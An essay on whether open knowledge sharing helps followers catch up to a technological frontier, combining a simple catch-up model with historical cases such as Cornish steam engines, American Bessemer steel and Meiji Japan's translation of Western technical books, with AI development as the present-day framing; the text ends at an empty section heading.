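# Does open knowledge sharing speed up catch-up to the capability frontier?

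## The question, the terms and a simple model of catching up

Technological catch-up happens when a firm, laboratory or country that is behind in a technology moves closer to the best anyone has achieved. Economists have mostly studied it in countries that import production methods and in firms that copy their rivals. The same questions now arise in artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of companies train the most capable models and others follow some months behind. One is whether those behind catch up faster when the leaders in a technology publish what they know, or whether everyone advances and the gap remains.

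Open knowledge sharing helps both followers and the leader, so it does not necessarily speed up catch-up. A follower who can read how something works does not have to spend years rediscovering it. The leader also reads what its rivals publish and can adopt any improvements they make to its ideas.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work through this for one kind of shared progress, the falling cost of training AI models. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training has an "access effect", since more people can afford a model of a given standard. It also has a "performance effect", since every developer, including the richest, can get a better model for the same budget. If everyone has equal access to the improvements, capabilities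 spread to more people, but the biggest spenders stay ahead. The exception is a technology whose performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader had almost no room left to improve.

Arguments about openness easily confuse three quantities. The *frontier* is the highest level of capability anyone has reached at a given date, and openness may change how fast it moves. The *level gap* is the difference in capability, on the same date, between the leader, who is at the frontier, and a follower, who is trying to reach it. The *time lag* is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level, and the leader's time advantage over its nearest rival is its *lead*. If a follower reaches in June the level the leader reached in December, the time lag is six months, but the level gap in June depends on how much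 the leader has improved since December. *Catch-up* here means a fall in the time lag or the level gap, so a follower can progress rapidly without catching up.

### How knowledge gets out

Openness takes several forms, which give followers different things. A follower can learn from a published result that a goal is reachable, and roughly how good the best attempt is. A published method or design describes how to reach the goal, and published code puts the method in a form that a computer can run. An AI developer can also release a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone can download and modify the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many such "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, without which the recipient cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Firms also license inventions to one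 another, and employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them. In a few industries, competing firms have freely released their designs and results and built on one another's, which the economic historian Robert Allen called collective invention.

Rivals can also get knowledge that its owner would rather keep, through leaks, spying, or buying the product and taking it apart. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of AI release, lists leakage, theft, independent development and foreign release as channels that may each run at a different speed. The effect of publication is therefore how much sooner a rival learns something from a paper than it would have otherwise.

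That second date may come early. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms in the 1980s and found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year. A later study, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations to measure the spread of scientific papers. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology in the same companies. This is some evidence that publishing speeds up the spread of knowledge, though science and technology also differ in other ways. These figures are consistent with Mansfield's shorter ones because firms hear about a rival's process well before they cite it in their own work.

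### What a follower needs in order to use it

*Codified knowledge* is knowledge written down so that a stranger can use it. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people pick up through practice and from each other, such as knowing which of forty settings on a furnace matters. Publication spreads the codified part. According to von Hippel's *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), much of the know-how engineers need is very specialised and unpublished, so they either develop it themselves or ask other specialists, often at competing firms. The two kinds of knowledge seem to spread best together. In *The network advantage* (2026), a study of AI patenting across Chinese regions, the regions at the centre of scientific co-authorship networks did better at patenting, which the study attributes to written and personal channels complementing each other. Strong regions presumably also attract co-authors, so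 some of the causation may run the other way.

Even codified knowledge is of little use to a reader who cannot understand it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, the standard treatment of this problem, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Research therefore produces new findings and also makes a firm better at understanding other people's. Manufacturing experience and advanced training build the same ability. Hiring experts has limited benefit because they still have to learn the firm's own routines and needs, which are largely tacit.

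Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea with data on 1,719 business units in American manufacturing. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to use. Basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science, which is closer to its needs. Research spending did rise more with the relevance of basic science than with that of applied science. The evidence is indirect because the data contained no measure of absorptive capacity itself.

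A harsher consequence is what they call "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. It no longer recognises which new developments matter, so it sees no reason to invest, and the longer it waits, the more it has to learn. If that is right, publication most helps followers who are close to the frontier and may hardly help those far behind.

### Why firms are expected to keep secrets

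Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives the classic account of secrecy. Information is costly to produce and cheap to pass on. Once it exists, society does best if everyone can have it for free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it. Selling it is also difficult, because any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Buyers also cannot know what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying. Patents help only in part, because using an idea reveals some of it and because staff move between firms. Firms therefore tend to keep their findings secret and profit from them while they can.

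Arrow also saw that restricting the flow of information makes research less efficient everywhere, because earlier information is the main input to invention apart from the inventor's talent. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research managers for *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. They argue that when each advance in a technology builds on the last, strong protection of one firm's achievement may slow the general advance. They doubt that the semiconductor industry could have moved as fast as it did in the 1950s and 1960s under strict protection. A secretive leader may therefore keep its lead while the whole field, including the leader, moves more slowly.

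Whether leaks really discourage research is less settled than Arrow's argument suggests. The more rivals give away, the more a firm gains from being able to understand it, and in chemicals and in electrical equipment Cohen and Levinthal found that research spending was higher where more knowledge spilled over. (The result was a little short of statistical significance under one of their methods.)

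### A model of the gap

A small model makes it easier to see what openness has to change to produce catch-up. It adapts an idea from *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966). To explain why better-educated farmers adopted new methods sooner, Nelson and Phelps assumed that the technology in use improves in proportion to its distance from the best technology known, at a rate that rises with education. In their model, the gap never closes as long as the frontier keeps moving. It settles at a size that is larger when the frontier moves faster and smaller when people are better educated.

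In their model, the follower does no research of its own. In the version below, it does some. The numbers are only illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and not based on measurements.

Measure capability on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a multiplication by about 2.7. The leader's capability L grows by g units a year. The follower's capability F grows by r units a year from its own work, and the follower also closes a share f of the level gap each year by learning from the leader:

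dL/dt = g

dF/dt = r + f × (L − F)

Subtract one line from the other and the level gap G = L − F changes at the rate g − r − fG. When the gap is wide there is a lot to copy, and the gap shrinks. As it narrows there is less left to copy, until the follower's learning only just makes up for its slower research. There the gap rests:

**steady level gap = (g − r) / f**

The leader advances g units a year, so it was at the follower's present level this long ago:

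**time lag = (g − r) / (g × f)**

Both formulas assume that the leader advances faster than the follower does through its own research (g > r). Otherwise, the follower eventually catches up.

| What sharing changes | g | r | f | Level gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting case) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| The follower learns twice as fast | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 months |
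| Only the frontier speeds up | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 7 months |
| Both of these | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.35 | 3.5 months |
| Leader's pace and follower's own research both rise by a fifth | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 6 months |
| The follower learns twice as fast but drops its own research | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 months |

In the starting case, the leader's capability is about 1.65 times the follower's. Doubling f halves both the gap and the lag, which is what people usually have in mind when they say that openness helps followers. If only the frontier speeds up, the follower improves at the leader's pace once the gap has settled, so it advances by 1.2 units a year instead of 1 but is a month further behind. If sharing raises the leader's pace and the follower's own research in the same proportion, the lag stays at six months while the gap widens.

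Sharing probably speeds up progress at the frontier, at least in some settings. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, analysed 6.8 million attempts at problems in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1. In the model they fit to these data, an inventor either starts afresh or improves one part of the best existing solution. If everyone starts afresh, the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, but records come far more often if some people build on the current best. Records accumulated faster than the logarithm in all nine fields, which is consistent with the frontier moving faster when people can see and build on the best solution so far. However, all nine fields have a clear measure of success, and the pattern may not carry over to industries that lack one.

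With complete openness, f is so large that the gap disappears. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers AI laboratories that publish every finding immediately, so they all work from one shared frontier and none gains an advantage from its own research. That removes much of the reason to race, but any research a laboratory keeps private restores it.

In reality r and f also affect each other. If copying is easy, a follower may prefer to wait and copy. Eeckhout and Jovanovic (2002), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Inequality*, built a model in which this free-riding outweighs the benefit of imitation, so easier spillovers produce more inequality between firms. The last row of the table shows a mild version, in which the follower learns twice as fast but gives up its own research and ends exactly where it began. Absorptive capacity makes this worse, because a follower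 that stops doing research eventually finds it harder to learn, so f falls as well.

A single disclosure helps the follower only temporarily, unlike a steady flow of them. Suppose that in the starting case a leak brings the follower level with the leader for a day, after which everything goes on as before. The lag grows back to 2.4 months after half a year, 3.8 months after a year and 5.2 months after two. To keep its gain, the follower would need further disclosures or stronger research of its own.

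Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies almost the same equation to a race between two national AI programmes, with capability measured on an index instead of a logarithmic scale. When the model is fitted to several targets, including an assumed lag of six months, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion from the leader. Gan states that this share is implied by the model and has not been measured directly, and the same caution applies to any value of f for AI. The paper also distinguishes the time lag from the time a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The catch-up time is longer because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. In the starting case above, it is about 8.3 months, compared with a lag of six.

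### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's omissions affect only the details. Capability is not a single number, and a follower may match the frontier in one skill and be years behind in another. The logarithmic scale also affects the results. In Nelson and Phelps's original equation, a faster frontier widens the level gap but slightly shortens the time lag. With an absorption rate of 1, speeding up the frontier from 1 to 1.2 cuts the lag from 8.3 months to 7.9. A one-month change in the table should therefore carry little weight, but the large effects of f are more reliable.

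The model's serious omission is equipment and money. It assumes that a follower can close the whole level gap by learning, which is often untrue. A laboratory that knows everything its rival knows but has a tenth of the computing power will train a weaker AI model. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest spenders on AI computing have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens the gap even when methods are shared. Releasing a trained AI model avoids this problem for a while, because recipients don't have to pay for the training. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* acknowledges that differences in computing power and expertise can keep users unequal even then.

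A rough correction assumes that equipment accounts for 0.3 units of the gap and that the follower can close only the rest by learning. The starting lag becomes 9.6 months. Doubling f reduces it to 6.6 months, a cut of less than a third, compared with a half in the simple model. If the leader shared everything it knows perfectly and instantly, the follower would still be 3.6 months behind, and only more equipment would bring it closer.

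## Ironmasters and mine engineers who published their results

In several nineteenth-century industries, competing firms published what they learned, although Arrow's argument predicts that they would keep it to themselves. Allen (1983), in *Collective invention*, drew the idea of collective invention from the ironmasters of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. As Nuvolari recounts in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001), these firms spent little on research, but when one built a new blast furnace, it told its competitors how it had done so and how well the furnace ran. According to Cogwheels' *Collective invention* (2004), a short summary of Allen's article, this information spread through informal networks and through engineering societies and their publications, so even a firm only considering entering the industry could easily learn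 the best practice.

Nobody at the time could calculate the best shape for a furnace, so each new one was in effect an experiment that its builder had already paid for. The next firm could look at the results and build a little taller or blow in hotter air. Over the 25 years, furnace height and blast temperature rose steadily in small steps, and the furnaces used less fuel and made cheaper iron.

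The ironmasters and their engineers had reasons to publish their results. Better furnaces raised the value of Cleveland's iron mines, so a firm with a stake in the mines recouped some of what it lost by helping its competitors. Firms also hired engineers for one furnace at a time, and an engineer looking for his next job wanted people to know how well his last furnace had performed.

This evidence shows that the district advanced as a whole, but not whether its worst firms gained on its best. Allen's other work suggests that a follower may need more than good information. *The Peculiar Productivity History of American Blast Furnaces, 1840–1913* (Allen, 1977) compares ironmaking in the United States with that in four European countries. American productivity hardly grew between 1840 and 1870, which includes most of Cleveland's period of sharing, and then grew rapidly until 1890. American ironmasters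 had to apply whatever they knew of British practice to the ores available to them, and changes in those ores account for much of this history.

### Watt's engine and what it cost

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall provide better evidence, because their engineers measured how well their engines performed. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines, and their coal had to come by sea from Wales, so mine owners cared a great deal about how much an engine burned. They judged engines by their *duty*, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal, which weighed 94 pounds in the Cornish reports.

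Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 wasted fuel because it heated and cooled its cylinder at every stroke. The engineer John Smeaton varied the parts of a small model one by one until he found the best combination, and in 1772 he built an engine with a duty of 9.45 million, almost double what anyone had managed before. James Watt's separate condenser, which he patented in 1769, kept the cylinder hot by cooling the steam in another vessel. His engines began at a duty of about 18 million and eventually reached 26 million.

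Parliament extended the patent to 1800. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton supplied drawings, supervision and a few important parts at cost, and made their profit from a royalty. Each mine paid them a third of the value of the coal it saved every year compared with using a Newcomen engine. They put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall on these terms.

The royalty depended on the assumed efficiency of the Newcomen engine. Pole (1844), in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, gives the agreed standard as a duty of about 7 million, which left out Smeaton's improvements. Where the standard engine would burn 100 bushels of coal, a Watt engine with a duty of 20 million would burn about 35, so the mine would save 65 bushels and owe the price of nearly 22. If the standard had been Smeaton's best engine, the mine would have owed the price of about 13.

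Mine owners accepted the terms gladly at first but came to hate them. Their bills were largest in winter, when the mines had the most water to pump and produced the least. Boulton and Watt also refused to license the condenser to local engineers who wanted to improve on it, such as Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781. Some mines installed pirate engines and challenged the patent in court, but they lost in 1799. When the patent ran out a year later, Cornish mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt.

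According to Nuvolari, mine owners were content to be rid of the royalty when the patent ended, and for about a decade they neglected both the upkeep and the improvement of their engines. Performance had probably begun to decline before then. Pole reports an average duty of 19.6 million for 17 Watt engines in 1793 and 15.8 million for 21 engines in 1798.

### Lean's Engine Reporter

In 1811 a group of Cornish mine managers, known as captains, decided to publish a monthly report on the engines at work in the county. They gave the job to Joel Lean, a respected captain, and his sons continued it after he died. *Lean's Engine Reporter* listed each engine's cylinder size, load, number and length of strokes, coal consumption and duty. The captains wanted to find and spread the best practice quickly, and to encourage competition among the engineers.

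In 1812, Richard Trevithick installed a new kind of engine at the Wheal Prosper mine. It let in high-pressure steam for a small part of the stroke, then cut off the supply, and the expanding steam pushed the piston the rest of the way. The steam then passed to a condenser, as in Watt's engine. Trevithick did not patent the design and left others free to copy it, and it became the standard layout for Cornish pumping engines.

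Sometimes the reports seem to have been enough to raise duty without a new engine. When the inspectors first measured Boulton and Watt's Stray Park engine in 1811, its duty was 16 million. Three years later it was 32 million, level with the best in the county. But most progress came from many small changes: higher pressures, an earlier cut-off, bigger boilers and more care to keep heat from escaping. Pole thought the changes were so gradual that it was hard to say who had made which. By his figures, which Nuvolari quotes, average duty rose from 28 million to over 50 million between 1821 and the early 1840s, and the duty of the best engines rose from 47 million to over 100 million.

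Nuvolari explains the sharing partly by the technology. Engineers had no theory they could rely on, and dozens of details affected how an engine performed. The best they could do was extrapolate from existing engines, and every published result gave them one more to work from.

The way Cornwall financed its mines also encouraged sharing. Investors, known as adventurers, usually divided a mine into 64 shares, and most of them held shares in several mines, so they lost little when a coal-saving method spread from one of their mines to the others. John Taylor, a leading mine owner, wrote in 1830 that the adventurers were "not the partisans of any individual engineer or engine maker". The engineers worked for several mines on separate commissions, so a high duty in the *Reporter* was good advertising.

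Bad memories of Boulton and Watt also made patents unpopular in Cornwall. Before 1813, Cornwall had taken out about 9% of British steam-engine patents. Over the next four decades, when it led the world in steam engineering, its share was below 1%, according to *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* (Bessen and Nuvolari, 2019). The custom of sharing designs freely spread them quickly, but the dislike of patents could slow the spread of good designs that carried a royalty. When Arthur Woolf came home from London in 1812 with a patented two-cylinder engine and asked for a share of the fuel savings, most mines waited until his patent expired in 1818. James Sims patented another two-cylinder engine in 1841. It had the second-highest duty in the *Reporter*, but other mines still didn't want it.

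### Whether the worse engines caught up

Everyone agrees that Cornish engines improved, but by one measure the average engine fell further behind relative to the best. Pole did not make the comparison himself, but dividing his averages by his figures for the best engines gives about 60% in 1821 and about 50% some twenty years later.

The duties in the table below come from the yearly figures that Lean's sons published in 1839, except those for 1798, which are Pole's. The last two columns are new calculations from these duties. The final column shows how long before each date the best engine had first reached that date's average duty. This is a rough measure of the time lag, with the average engine as the follower.

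| Year | Average duty (millions) | Best engine (millions) | Average as share of best | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1798 | 15.8 | 27.5 | 57% | about 20 years |
| 1814 | 20.6 | 32.0 | 64% | over 20 years |
| 1821 | 28.2 | 42.8 | 66% | 7 years |
| 1826 | 30.5 | 45.2 | 67% | 12 years |
| 1828 | 37.1 | 76.8 | 48% | 11 years |
| 1833 | 46.6 | 84.3 | 55% | 6 years |
| 1838 | 48.7 | 84.2 | 58% | 11 years |

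(Pole's 47 million for the best engine of 1821 is higher than the Leans' figure, perhaps because he used a single month.)

Until 1826 the average engine did roughly two-thirds as well as the best. The best engines then improved sharply, around the time that Samuel Grose introduced a way of insulating engines against heat loss, which he also declined to patent. The average engine's duty rose by more than half between 1826 and 1834, but it did not get back to two-thirds of the best. The time lag fell from decades to between 6 and 12 years, then moved up and down without a trend. From the 1820s Cornwall looks much like the case in the simple model where the lag holds steady and the gap widens.

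The early fall in the lag overstates how much the average engine improved. The best engines had barely improved between 1792 and the first years of the *Reporter*, so when the average engine slightly surpassed Watt's best, the lag fell by some twenty years almost at once. The level gap is also flawed, because it depends on how many engines the *Reporter* covered. That number rose from 21 in 1812 to 61 in 1836, and the best of 61 engines will tend to be further above the average than the best of 21, even if nothing else has changed.

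The age of the engines is probably the biggest complication. Bessen and Nuvolari point out that most improvements arrived in Cornwall with new engines, because mines could not systematically fit them to old ones. One large engine at the Wheal Vor mine averaged a duty of 55 million in 1828 and 62 million in 1835, a gain of 12%, while the best duty in the county rose by 19%. Mine owners could read about better engines every month and still have good reason to keep an old one, because a new engine was a big investment and one built a few years later would be better still. So the engineers may have caught up with one another while the engines did not, and the averages can't separate the two.

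### Beyond the county

Anyone outside Cornwall could in principle have used the reports, but few seem to have done so. The Spectator's *Steam-Engines in Cornwall* (1829), a letter from Cornwall printed that October, eighteen years after the reports began, listed the duties of some local engines. Its writer expected readers to ask why engines elsewhere did not do as well, and knew of no publication that drew the attention of scientific men to the Cornish ones. In 1844, Pole was still answering objections that the Cornish figures could not be right, partly by pointing to a Cornish engine at Old Ford, outside the county. He described a Cornish gauge for the water in a boiler as "almost unknown out of the county".

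Coal prices explain much of this. In later work, Nuvolari and the economist Bart Verspagen found that the Cornish design spread slowly in the parts of Britain where coal was cheap. A coal mine owner's fuel cost him very little, so a more economical engine was worth little to him. It is hard to call him a follower, since he wasn't trying to reach the Cornish frontier. Any measure of how far the rest of Britain lagged behind Cornwall would mix people who couldn't build the better engine with people who had no use for one.

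Cornwall lost its lead in copper even though it led the world in pumping engines. Its share of the world's copper production fell from about two-thirds in the 1820s to a tenth in the 1860s and 3% in the 1870s, because miners elsewhere had found deposits that were cheaper to mine.

### How much Watt's patent held things back

Some economists treat Cornwall as a natural experiment, with a patent before 1800 and open sharing afterwards. *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* (2008), an article from the American free-market foundation FEE, notes that duty did not rise between 1786 and 1800. It says duty grew 3.8% a year from 1772 to 1813 and 8.5% a year from 1814 to 1852, "more than twice as fast". It gets those rates by dividing the total gain by the number of years. Compound rates, the usual way to compare growth, are about 2.3% and 3.9% for the same figures. Progress was still clearly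 faster in the open period, but the difference is smaller.

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argued that Watt's patent and the lawsuits over it delayed the industrial revolution by a couple of decades, according to Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010). The economists George Selgin and John Turner have disputed this twice. *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (Selgin and Turner, 2006) accuses Boldrin and Levine of distorting the historical record. Nuvolari reads the patent as covering every engine with a separate condenser and every engine worked by steam, while Selgin and Turner reply that English law at the time allowed a patent only on a particular device, such as the condenser, and not on a general idea.

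*Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011) accepts that high-pressure engines developed only after Watt's patent had expired, but attributes the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. It even suggests that the patent sped up their development, because Trevithick took up high-pressure steam, which people thought obsolete, to get around it. The historian Sean Bottomley found new archival evidence in defence of Watt's patent. His *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* (2021) describes Boulton and Watt as reluctant litigators who were willing in the end to license their technology.

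Watt's patent expired in 1800, but duty began to climb only after 1811. If the patent had been the main obstacle, duty should have started to climb sooner, so the claim that the patent set Britain back two decades looks weak. By the time duty rose, the *Reporter* and Trevithick's engine had appeared within about a year of each other, and no one can say how much of the rise each caused. The claim that open reporting helped engineers get much more out of a good, freely available design still looks fairly strong.

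Watt's patent also affected two kinds of follower differently. A mine willing to pay could have the best engine in the world, but rival engineers who wanted to build on the condenser could not get permission, at least for much of the patent's life.

### Steel rails in America

In steel, a country that started behind overtook the leader. In Britain in 1855, Henry Bessemer patented a way to make steel quickly and cheaply by blowing air through molten iron. The first commercial attempts failed because nobody could control the carbon and phosphorus. Bessemer began selling steel in 1858, and railways soon wanted it because steel rails lasted much longer than iron ones.

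The American engineer Alexander Holley visited Bessemer's works in 1862, and three years later he acquired the American rights for his partners, along with detailed plans for a mill. A rival group held patents on other parts of the process. In 1866 the two groups pooled their patents and licensed them to other firms for $5,000 and a royalty of about $5 a ton, around 3% of the price of steel.

According to Bessen and Nuvolari, a licence came with plans for a plant, training for two people at the pool's works in Troy, New York, and the right to keep visiting afterwards. In return, the buyer had to open its own plant to the other licensees. The leading engineers met often to discuss technical problems, and one of them, John Fritz, remembered them all as "a band of loving brothers". Staff also moved from mill to mill, and from 1874 to 1877 Holley wrote a series of technical reports for the licensees.

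Between 1867 and 1877, the price of a ton of steel rail, less the cost of the pig iron in it, fell from $122 to $27. American output caught up with Britain's by 1879 and then passed it. A steep tariff on British rails and a railway boom helped a great deal, so sharing was not the only cause. American firms bought the basic technology from the leader, but most of their later improvements came from what they told one another, much as Chinese AI developers now learn from one another's releases. Documents alone were not enough. The firms also relied on Holley himself, who planned six of the early mills and advised on two more. The one mill that did not use a Holley design was inefficient and failed.

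The American steelmakers cooperated less after ten years. In 1877 they formed a new pool around their remaining patents, including ten of Holley's, and limited it to firms that already made Bessemer steel. In *Episodes of Collective Invention* (2003), Meyer dates the American episode from 1866 to 1885 and sees a common pattern in steel and early personal computers. People experiment with a new invention and share their results through a social network, and some of them start firms. If those firms then keep their research secret, the network disappears.

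### Why the sharing stops

Bessen and Nuvolari offer an explanation for this pattern that doesn't depend on goodwill. Early on, a new technology usually competes with an older, more expensive one. Producers using the new technology can't expand quickly enough to replace the older one, so producers using the older technology largely set the price.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a ton of rails costs $100 to make the old way and $60 the new way, and that the new mills can supply only a small part of the market, so rails still sell for about $100. One new mill then cuts its cost to $50 and tells another new mill how. The second mill makes an extra $10 a ton, but it was already producing at full capacity, so the price doesn't change and the first mill loses nothing. The first mill may well gain if the second shares its own improvements in return. Once there are enough new mills to supply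 everyone, competition drives the price down towards $60. A mill with costs of $50 then has a competitive advantage that it would lose by sharing its method.

In their formal model, a patent on such an improvement is worth over four times as much after the old technology has gone as before. (Even in the early period, a firm would do slightly better to license an improvement than to give it away, if bargaining cost nothing. They think free exchange wins when bargaining is expensive and everyone expects a stream of further improvements.)

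American power weaving fits the model well. In the early 1820s, the Boston Manufacturing Company could charge another firm a one-time fee of $15 for a licence to use its loom, but it made over $200 a year by running the loom itself. It stopped patenting its important inventions and selling licences to outsiders. Its methods of power transmission spread quickly through the industry. By 1833 power looms had completely replaced handlooms for coarse cloth. The number of loom patents jumped at about that time, and inventors patented all the significant inventions of the 1840s and 1850s. Sharing lasted far longer in Cornwall, where the limit was the number of workable mines rather than a temporary shortage of skilled people, and the *Reporter* did not close until 1904.

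A lack of tacit knowledge often limited expansion. William Gilmour, who built the loom that came to dominate the American industry, sold his drawings for $10, yet he couldn't get his own loom to work until a weaver with experience of English looms showed him how. In an earlier version of their paper (2017), Bessen and Nuvolari remark that only a small community often has the skills to apply what its members share. A leader loses little by publishing when its rivals can read the drawings but can't yet hire weavers with the skills to use them.

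This history is hard to use as evidence of how openness affects followers, because it contains few cases in which a leader kept publishing to rivals who had everything else they needed to overtake it. Firms shared most freely while shortages of skilled people, ore or equipment kept rivals from taking their customers. When those shortages eased and well-informed rivals could have become a threat, the firms in weaving and steel largely stopped sharing.

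## Japan's translation of Western technical knowledge

British engineers and inventors described the machines of the Industrial Revolution in manuals and patents that were open to anyone, but most of the world's people couldn't read them. The Cornish mine captains and American steelmakers, by contrast, had written for readers who shared their language and trade. Japan's government had to pay to make the published knowledge accessible to its people.

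*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) counts the technical books in library catalogues for 33 languages. The count covers applied science, industry, technology, commerce and agriculture, but not pure science or medicine. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic had access to 71, and a reader of Chinese, Hindi or Japanese was hardly better off.

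### New words, then books

American warships arrived in 1853 to force Japan open after two centuries of isolation. The shogunate, Japan's military government, responded by founding an Institute of Barbarian Books to prepare English–Japanese dictionaries. Japanese had no words for the telegraph, the railway or the steam engine, and readers could not understand the English words when translators spelled out their sounds in Japanese. French and German translators did not have this problem. A French reader, for example, can guess what "telegraph" means because French uses the same Greek roots. The Japanese translators also had to agree on one word for each foreign term, or two manuals might use different names for the same part.

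Translators built the new words from Chinese characters, which every literate Japanese person knew. In 1866, for example, Fukuzawa Yukichi translated "telegraph" as *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". The first dictionary came out in 1862 in only 200 copies, and a much larger printing followed in 1866. The second dictionary, published in 1871, had two to three times as many words, many of them technical. The Japanese language gained about 100 new words a year before the 1860s, around 500 a year in the 1860s, and over 1,000 a year after the second dictionary. The Americans had demonstrated a working locomotive and a telegraph in 1854, but the rate hardly changed in the next few years, so seeing the machines was apparently not enough to raise it.

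The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, paid for translation on a large scale. Of the people Juhász and colleagues could identify as translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885, 74% worked for the state. Private publishers had little reason to translate, since a rival could paraphrase a translation and sell it as his own, which is the problem Arrow described. Japanese translators had translated 8 Western technical books between 1500 and 1860. By 1900 the total was 608. Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese, translated or original, published by 1880, and 2,823 published by 1890. The 1890 figure is higher than the 1870 total for any European language except English and French.

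All this was expensive, especially as the government was also building schools and hiring foreign teachers. A land tax introduced in 1873 paid for much of it. By 1884 Japan was collecting about eight times as much tax per person as China.

### The delay before exports changed

Japan had opened to trade in 1858, but in 1883 about 80% of its exports were still primary products such as raw materials and food. Manufactures' share of exports tripled by 1896 and stayed at around 60% until the Second World War. None of the other regions in the study saw a comparable rise between 1880 and 1910. Income per person grew by 0.6% a year from 1870 to 1885 and 1.4% a year from 1885 to 1900.

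The books and the exports arrived at about the same time as many other changes, so Juhász and colleagues compared industries. If the books mattered, the industries with the most to learn from British technology should have grown fastest, but only after people could read about that technology in Japanese.

To measure how much an industry could learn, they used summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852 and 460 English-language manuals, most of them from the middle of the nineteenth century. They turned each body of text into a long list of numbers, one for every word or two-word phrase. A term that occurs often gets a high number, unless it occurs in nearly every text. They then compared the list for the patents, P, with the list for an industry's manuals, M:

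**British Patent Relevance = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)**

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the products. The bottom corrects for length, so that a long manual doesn't score highly just for being long. The score is 0 if the texts have no terms in common and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only three terms, "spindle", "engine" and "hearth". The patents score 3, 4 and 0 on them, and the yarn manuals score 4, 3 and 0. The top of the fraction is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so yarn has a relevance of 0.96. Charcoal manuals that score 0, 3 and 4 have a relevance of 0.48. Real relevance values are far lower because the vocabulary is so large. Textile yarn had the highest, at 0.146, while lead, spices and charcoal had values of about 0.007.

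The measure does not depend on which books the Japanese translated, because officials may have picked books for industries they already expected to do well. Using their choices would then have made the comparison circular.

### Japan compared with 36 other regions

Juhász and colleagues then collected trade records covering 37 regions and 93 industries to see whether exports grew faster between 1880 and 1910 in the more relevant industries. They allowed each region its own average growth rate, so they were comparing industries within a region. They also estimated productivity from the trade data. If a country's sales of a product grow by more than the buyers' demand and its general trade with them would predict, the country has presumably become better at making that product.

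The table shows the difference in annual growth, in percentage points, between two industries one standard deviation apart in relevance. The middle row is the sum of two of the study's coefficients.

| Regions | Exports | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| Others speaking mainly English, French, German or Italian | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| All the rest | −7.0 | −0.3 |

In regions without a large technical literature, exports grew more slowly in the industries that had the most to learn, the reverse of what happened in Japan. Regions with one of the four main languages did significantly better than those without, as Juhász and colleagues emphasize, but the total effect in those regions was still close to zero. They explain the difference from Japan by its late start, which left it with more to learn. This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves only one country with a large positive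 effect.

The second test measures Japan's export growth from 1875 to a series of later years. Up to 1880, exports from an industry one standard deviation higher in relevance grew about 10 percentage points a year more slowly, much as in other poor regions. By 1890 the relationship was very slightly positive, and by 1895 it was clearly positive, at nearly 3 percentage points a year. Because these growth rates all start in 1875, slow growth in the early years lowers the later figures, so the turn probably came in the 1880s, when the stock of Japanese technical books was growing fastest.

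The figure for 1875 to 1910 is only 1.4 points a year, far below 12. The two tests use different starting dates and different sets of industries. In the larger set, the typical Japanese industry's exports grew by 4% a year but the average was −5%, so some industries must have collapsed, and collapses weigh heavily in this kind of calculation. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. The effect remains when the calculation leaves out textiles, covers only manufacturing, or uses later British patents or American ones.

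### Cotton mills in Japan and China

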